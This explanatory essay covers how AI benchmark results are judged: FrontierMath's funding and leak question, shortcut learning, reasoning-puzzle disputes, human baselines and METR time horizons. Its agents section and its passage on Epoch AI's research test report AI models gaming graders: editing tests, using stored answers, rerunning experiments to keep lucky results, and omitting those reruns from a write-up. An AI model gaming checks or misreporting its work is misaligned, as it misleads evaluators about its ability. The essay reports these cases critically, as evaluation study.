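
### FrontierMath

For FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI had mathematicians write several hundred original problems and kept nearly all of them private. It announced the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI reported a record score with its o3 model the following month. Most people learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

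In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI had needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and it admitted that many of the mathematicians had not known about the arrangement. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong post that started the dispute, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

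Such a promise is hard for outsiders to check, and it doesn't rule out subtler uses, such as picking the version of a model that does best on the test. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer also objected to the 50 withheld solutions, because OpenAI would still own and see the problem statements. A company with the statements could, in principle, pay mathematicians to solve them.

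Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The early scores did look odd, but differences in test conditions could explain them without a leak. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI noted that the announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own run of o3-mini scored 11%. It suggested that the higher scores might come from far more computing, extra tools or a majority vote over many attempts.

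The withheld problems later allowed a direct comparison. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports results for Tiers 1–3, the main set, and Tier 4, a small research-level set.

| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions OpenAI had | Solutions withheld from OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

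If OpenAI's access had helped, the scores in the first column should be higher. They are ten points higher for Tiers 1–3, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and lower for Tier 4. Neither difference is statistically significant. This is evidence against a large leak, but the withheld sets are too small to exclude a moderate one. The Tier 4 comparison is a better test because Epoch AI withheld those problem statements too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

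Errors in the problems turned out to be the bigger fault. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. If a third of the old answers were wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 67%. Scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable, because the test changed. Wrong answers in the key can also help detect leaks, since a model that gives the same wrong answer has probably seen the key.

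By September, Tier 4 was no longer hard enough to separate the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) adds that Astra had solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. If the arrangement stayed the same, OpenAI's access to the problems cannot explain this result. Epoch AI had withheld 20 of the original 48 private problems from OpenAI and removed seven of the 48 in June, so OpenAI had not seen at least 13 of the remaining 41. Astra missed at most one of those.

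A test can avoid leaked solutions completely by using problems nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, which a model must prove or disprove in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

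## Right answers reached by an easier route

A model can score well on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure, even if the questions are new and the answer key is sound. In a classic case from the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic for German audiences by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading cues his trainer unknowingly gave through body language. Hans was right 89% of the time when the trainer knew the answer, and 6% of the time when he did not.

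Arithmetic doesn't require a questioner who knows the answer, but when Pfungst used questioners who didn't, the horse Clever Hans could no longer answer correctly. Testers of AI models similarly remove information the task should need, change details that should make no difference, raise the difficulty in steps, and then look at the model's working.

### Taking away half the question

In a natural language inference test, the solver reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A woman is talking to two men on a loading dock" implies that at least three people are there. A program that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing, which gets about a third of the answers right.

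*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reported that programs that see only the hypothesis do far better than chance, and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same check on ten datasets. For SNLI, a popular dataset, *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) gives 88.3% accuracy for a model that sees both sentences and 69.4% for one that sees only the hypothesis. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in them. An easy way to write a contradiction is to negate something, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that words such as "nobody" and "never" point to that answer. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in sentences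 written by language models.

The 69.4% score shows that a shortcut exists, but the model given both sentences may still compare them properly, even where it could have guessed. The 19-point gap doesn't measure understanding either. Scoring the full model only on the questions that the hypothesis-only program gets wrong is more informative. For a multiple-choice test, the tester can find which items are guessable by showing a model only the options, then score the full model on the rest.

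### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from the school arithmetic test GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers. The researchers, mostly at Apple, generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. They also made the questions harder by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer, such as a cheaper rate after 25 minutes in a phone-bill question, and then a discount on large bills. For the last test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

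| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The drop from new names and numbers is the weakest of these results. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant if one treats the original questions as a sample with its own error, as some critics do. The original score was above the centre of the new scores for 21 of the 25 models, but every model answered the same questions, so these 21 findings are not independent. The new versions also had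 slightly more three-digit answers, so they may have been a little harder. Contamination is another possible explanation.

The irrelevant clause had an effect too large to be chance. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then 88, of which five are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, o1-preview applied a 10% discount because prices had been lower the year before. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question usually didn't help. Some of these errors may come from a habit of using every number given, a shortcut that works on ordinary school problems, where nearly every number matters, but fails on an invoice full of irrelevant ones.

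Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current models cannot do "genuine logical reasoning" and instead replicate steps from their training data. Their own table already fit this view poorly, since two extra clauses made no difference to o1-preview, the newest model they tested. That model is now more than two years old. AI models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so the training data contained no solution to replicate.

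### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, another Apple team (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The team used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to spare, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

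The team ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution algorithm made no real difference.

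A sudden collapse is weaker evidence of a breakdown in reasoning than it looks, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 99.73%, whatever the size of the puzzle. It would solve seven disks 71% of the time, eight disks 50%, nine disks 25% and ten disks 6%. Its success rate would collapse even though its error rate per move stayed the same.

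However, the Apple data suggest that the slips became more frequent. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, which implies an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and tools

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came within days. Lawsen (2025) wrote it largely with Claude. It makes three objections, and some hold up much better than others.

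**Output limits.** Lawsen argued that models stop early because the list of moves is too long, and quoted one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long". But at ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen estimated that the limit would start to matter at about 12 or 13 disks. The models' lists also contained illegal moves, which stopping early doesn't explain. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports failures at about the same number of disks in runs where no output was cut off.

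Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted every such attempt as a failure. They later dropped these cases and pointed out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

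The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds because a boat that holds four allows an easier solution. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Nobody is separated from their agent at any point, so the solver needs no planning. Anyone who enlarges a puzzle in steps to make it harder therefore has to check that the larger versions are harder.

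Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data and that their aim was to test reasoning, not just get the answer. Both can be right. The models could solve the puzzle by writing code, but they could not carry out the 255 moves for eight disks in their own working. The Apple paper's title and conclusions go well beyond that second finding. Even Gary Marcus, who welcomed the paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), concedes that many people also fail with eight disks.

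A later experiment located the difficulty more precisely. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved 20 disks, more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each call to a small language model saw only the current position and returned one move. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

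p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.99, a million-move run would succeed about a third of the time when each move needs a lead of three votes, and about 99% of the time when it needs a lead of four. So a model can make single moves reliably enough and still fail over a long sequence. Credit for the full solution belongs to the whole system, including the people who divided the task into steps.

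Newer models get further before they fail. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all instances and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, but the ranking varied by puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved logic formulas up to level six but failed the Tower of Hanoi at level four, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Utsho and colleagues take abrupt collapse as a sign that models use rules of thumb instead of an algorithm, but the calculation above shows that a fixed slip rate can also produce it. Their Sudoku result looks odd, because four of the six models failed even the easiest level and none passed a harder one. The prompt gave the grid as a string of 81 characters, and any formatting error counted as a failure, so the format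 may explain these failures better than the difficulty of Sudoku does.

### Reading the working

Checking each step catches errors that checking only the final answer misses. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that started correctly on seven disks, made an illegal move at step 23, continued for 40 more steps and then output that all the disks were in place. A grader that checked only this final output would have passed it. *LEAD* (2026) requires the new position after every move, which distinguishes choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks.

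Written working is not a complete record of what a model computes, though. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that serious research has to study the internal processing as well. For example, researchers can look in the model's internal activity for a representation of the disks' positions, change it, and see whether the next move changes accordingly. If it does, the model was using that information. Such a result is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation in the output, but outsiders rarely have the access needed to run the test.

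### Agents that satisfy the grader

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, have more ways to get a good score without doing the work. They can change the test, look up a stored answer or write code that handles only the cases the grader checks. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reported that it had caught OpenAI's o3 doing such things in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on one set of software tasks and in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks. The rate was probably higher on the research tasks because the agent could read their scoring code. Both rates are minimums, since they include only the cases METR caught.

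ImpossibleBench, published in October 2025 by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, avoids the problem of detection by altering the tests to contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Because no honest pass was possible, that figure doesn't show what share of the model's passes on ordinary tests are fake.

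The problem continued in 2026, as the copied repairs on SWE-bench Pro and Kimi K3.1's use of hidden rules on Terminal-Bench show.

When an agent games the grader, the run doesn't show whether it can do the task. Counting the run as a success overstates the agent's ability, and counting it as a failure may understate it. Evaluators can repeat the task without giving the agent access to the scoring code, check the result with tests the agent has never seen, and publish the rate of gaming next to the score.

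### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies to such cases a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when asked to use that knowledge). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how the two can differ with the examples of a student who performs well by cheating and a competent student who panics and performs badly. Sceptics about language models usually consider only the first case, good performance without competence.

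Firestone's examples are mostly of the second kind. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor motor control hides what they know. Language models have similar problems with test formats. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding test formats lowered scores in four areas, and that the smallest models lost the most. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that critics had mistaken a failure to count for a failure to reason by analogy.

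It is less obvious where to look for competence in a language model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking for it in the probabilities the model assigns to sentences, and treating the model's answers to prompts as performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format but assigns a higher probability to the right ending than to a wrong one. This approach works for grammar or a short story but is harder to apply to a 255-move puzzle, where keeping track of the position is much of what the test measures.

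People can also use the distinction to excuse any failure, so someone who blames the test conditions should name the condition, remove it and see whether the system then succeeds. Firestone describes Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whose trainers taught him sign language because chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech. He still never learned the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the competence. The explanations in the replies to the Apple paper were tested in the same way. The systems succeeded at River Crossing once the impossible puzzles were removed, but they still failed at the Tower of Hanoi when asked for a few moves at a time.

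### When a shortcut is good enough

"It is only a shortcut" is a good objection to a claim that a system understands something or that its ability will transfer to new conditions. A program that finds contradictions by looking for the word "nobody" doesn't understand the sentences, and it will fail on text by people who write differently. But the objection doesn't defeat a claim about results if the shortcut will also be available in use. A company that needs the moves for 15 disks has no reason to care whether a model reasons through them or writes a standard program, as long as the model can run code when the company uses it.

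A classical program that spoofs the cross-entropy score has not sampled from the circuit's distribution, so its score is not evidence that it can do so. But if a customer only wanted strings that the circuit makes likely, the program would be a legitimate alternative to the quantum computer.

Sometimes the easier route remains available in practice, but the result is still worthless. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a program that identified malignant skin cancers partly by the ruler in the photograph. Photos of harmless growths were less likely to include one, presumably because doctors measure the growths that worry them. The program would lose this cue on a patient's own phone pictures. It might stay accurate in a clinic, but some of that accuracy would come from the doctor's suspicion, so it would be a poor second opinion. Clever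 Hans had the same limitation because he could answer sums only for people who already knew the answer.

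## Choosing the human or technical baseline for an AI result

A model's score can be valid, with new questions and a sound grader, without showing that the model is "better than humans". That claim also depends on the baseline, the performance the model has to beat. A human baseline comes from particular people who had a certain amount of time, pay, practice and equipment. Researchers also decide how many attempts the model gets and how much computing it may use. Any of these choices can change the result.

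### Which people, on what terms

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion compared with the control group.

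| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 |

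The models moved opinion by 13 or 14 points, depending on the experiment. That is 2.7 times the effect of the random workers but only 1.4 times that of the coached debaters. A press release could truthfully use either ratio. The highest estimate for any individual debater or lay persuader was 9.9 points, so the models' lead doesn't depend on averaging strong persuaders with weak ones.

The models' lead depended on speed and length. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A political campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down, so the unrestricted result is the better guide to what campaigns could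 do. But the tie is evidence against the claim that AI argues better than debating champions, if "better" means more persuasive for the same number of words.

The rules also disadvantaged the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The canvassers had to persuade strangers in writing, which is probably not how most of them gained their experience.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore call the model more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with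 a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

The result also depends on when researchers measure the effect. Among people who answered again five to ten months after discussing a policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision.

### What a human baseline should report

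In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines, covering design, recruitment, testing, analysis and documentation. They used it to review 115 earlier studies and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. They could only assess what each paper reported, so some of the baselines may have been better than they looked, but readers can't tell if a paper doesn't say who took the test.

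*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has similar requirements. Developers should state how many people took the human test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between that test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

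The number of participants strongly affects how precise a human baseline is. Suppose three experts average 70% on a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all such experts extends about 37 points either way, so a model that scores 85% has not clearly beaten the expert average. With 30 experts and the same spread, the interval shrinks to less than 6 points either way.

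### Attempts, time and money

A person usually takes a test once, while a developer can run a model many times and count the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This is useful only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt, such as a proof checker. Otherwise a customer doesn't know which of the ten answers to use.

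Repeated attempts at a task are rarely independent, because a model tends to fail in the same way each time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts could help only with the mixed third, raising the share solved to about two thirds at most. If attempts were independent, a model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would be expected to solve 99.9% of tasks within ten attempts.

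Giving both sides the same amount of time or money is fairer than counting attempts, but which side wins can still depend on the size of the budget. In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and gave human experts and AI agents equal total time. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but the reversal is still a reason to ask for results at more than one budget. Someone who published only the two-hour result could have claimed that AI had overtaken human researchers.

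### How METR turns human time into a score

METR's best-known measure uses people to set the difficulty of each task rather than to test whether a model beats them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

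METR's page on time horizons describes the method, as it stood before a new set of tasks in November 2026:

1. **Time the people.** METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and work as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For tasks without a reliable time, METR relies on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
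2. **Run the model.** The model gets six independent runs at each task, up to a limit on time and output. Reviewers check suspicious runs for gaming of the grader.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

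Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

### Errors in the human times

Suppose METR's contractors were slow, and typical experts would need only half as long for every task. The formula depends only on the ratio t/h, so halving every t would halve every model's h, and 27 hours would become 13.5. The trend over m months is

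horizon = starting horizon × 2^(m/3.6).

Halving all the horizons halves the starting value but leaves the doubling time of 3.6 months unchanged. Models would reach any given horizon 3.6 months later than in METR's figures. If the human times were too long by a factor of c, the delay would be 3.6 × log₂(c) months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the same pattern in METR's data. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were all faster or slower than usual, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, which gives a range of 12 to 62 hours for the November figure. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its average, which makes hard tasks look shorter. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

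The doubling time is accurate only if the recorded times are off by about the same factor for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. Suppose typical experts would match the recorded times on one-hour tasks but need twice as long on 32-hour tasks. An apparent rise from 1 hour to 32 would then be a rise from 1 to 64, or six doublings instead of five, and the doubling time would be 3.0 months instead of 3.6.

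METR's logistic fit assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI barely rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons between early and recent progress more than comparisons among current models, because the assumption nearly held for longer tasks.

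A more basic problem with long tasks is that there are few of them, and many lack measured human times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks, so it needed harder tasks before it could report a figure like 27 hours.

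METR also mostly uses tasks that a program can grade. In November it added some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable software tasks therefore can't be treated as a 27-hour horizon on research work in general.

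### Newcomers and maintainers

METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project. In its original paper, METR measured the effect of this on a small set of real tasks from its own codebase. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

If the same factor applied to METR's other tasks, a job that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. Measured in maintainers' time, models would reach any given horizon about 8 to 15 months later. This conversion is rough because most of METR's tasks are designed to need little background knowledge, so a maintainer's advantage on them would probably be smaller. METR recommends thinking of its human baseline as a new hire or a freelance contractor. A company choosing between a model and a freelancer can use the horizon directly, but a company considering replacing an engineer who has worked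 on the same software for five years needs the maintainer's time.

### Benchmark scores and controlled trials

Researchers can measure how an AI tool affects people's work by assigning it at random in a controlled trial. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 real tasks from open-source projects the developers knew well. They took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

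At about the same time, METR measured a horizon of roughly an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used. The two results are compatible. The trial's baseline was a person with years of experience on the project, whose code had to meet the project's standards. For its benchmark, METR compared models with newcomers and graded the results automatically. METR has since found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests grade it.

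The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and is not good evidence about current models. METR's follow-up, which began later that year, suggested a speedup. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

The follow-up also had trouble maintaining its no-AI condition because some developers did not want to take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do that way. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial underestimated the speedup. METR decided to change the design, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding-agent transcripts as another possible source of evidence. But a transcript shows only what happened with the AI, so someone still has to estimate how long the work would have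 taken without it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by using an older model as the baseline. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8. This was a pilot with a single task, and it doesn't measure uplift in the usual sense of how much better people do with a model than without one. Comparing two models is more useful for many employers, since their staff already use AI. Trials of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology still need a group without it.

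### A published discovery as the baseline

Epoch AI used a human research result as the standard. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a technique for the later stages of training that improved on a strong existing baseline. The human result was a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The first two models tested had never seen this technique, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

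GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% at equal training time. Owen's full report of the same name (2026) gives 2% for Claude Fable 5, which the summary treats as no improvement.

Both models had also tried to raise their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky results. If a method has no effect and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. Epoch AI excluded these gains. Sol's write-up omitted the repeated runs, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated what the model achieved.

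The baseline in this test is hard to match because people publish the methods that worked. Nobody knows how many human researchers would have found an equally good method with 3,000 GPU-hours, and most might well have failed. The test is good evidence that these models could not match a successful piece of human research in one try, but not that they are worse than a typical researcher. Giving a group of human researchers the same problem and budget would provide that comparison.

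The baseline also became less useful within months, because newer models had probably seen the paper in training and remembered details of it. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, and Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memory. Still, no model matched the human result, not even Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper, so part of the difficulty was carrying out the idea. To test invention again, Epoch AI needs a method that the newest models have not seen.

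### Human and classical baselines compared

Anyone who writes a better classical program can overturn a quantum advantage claim at any time, but human baselines don't usually move so suddenly. The debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, and their effect improved by one point, which was within the range of chance. Better algorithms, by contrast, cut the classical time for Sycamore's task from an estimated 10,000 years to seconds. A result against well-chosen people is therefore less likely to be overturned by a competitor that was overlooked. This holds only when people work unaided. Once they can use AI, the human baseline improves with every new model.

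Human results vary much more than those of a classical program, which anyone can rerun on the same hardware with nearly the same result. Experts may take very different times on the same task, and an expert who has already solved it can't provide a second independent time. This makes human performance expensive to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Two people per task would still leave a wide margin of error for each task. By comparison, the GPU time that removed the rest of Q-CTRL's lead would have cost about 30 dollars.

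## When it is fair to change the standard

Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in FrontierMath, and the models' scores changed, but few people would call that moving the goalposts. The test still measured whether a model could solve the problems, and some of the old answers had been wrong. Disputes start when someone changes what counts as success, for instance by requiring that a quantum computation also be useful, or that a program that beats the world chess champion also hold a conversation. Such a change can be reasonable, because a result sometimes shows that the old test was easier than people thought, but it can also be a way to avoid admitting a mistake. Readers can tell which it is more easily if someone wrote the standard down before the result came in.

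### Writing the standard down first

A dated public statement should fix six things:

1. the test items, or the rule for drawing them at random;
2. the scoring rule and the pass mark;
3. the conditions for both sides, including tools, attempts and money;
4. who judges, and who decides if the wording turns out to be ambiguous;
5. the closing date, and how long challengers have to respond;
6. what each outcome will mean, including failure.

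The time given to challengers matters most for quantum advantage. Hangleiter admits that his own criterion, that no classical machine can do the task "at the time", is vague because it depends on how long people get to try. Six months would have been enough for classical programmers to match IBM's 2023 experiment, both of its 2026 sampling circuits and Q-CTRL's simulation. It would have been too short for Sycamore, whose claim stood for two years. A claimant could call a result provisional for six months, but should still expect that some results will be matched later.

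Standards sometimes need fixing after the results are in. Whoever fixes one should keep the old scores visible, give the changed test a new version number, explain what prompted the change, and rescore every system, including those whose scores nobody had questioned.

### Bets and prizes

A public bet gives someone a reason to object to vague wording before the result is known. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 3.5 to 1.5 and collected. The rules of chess determined the result, so nobody had to judge the bet. Levy then set a new challenge without reinterpreting the old one, by helping fund a prize for the first program to beat him. Deep Thought won it in 1989.

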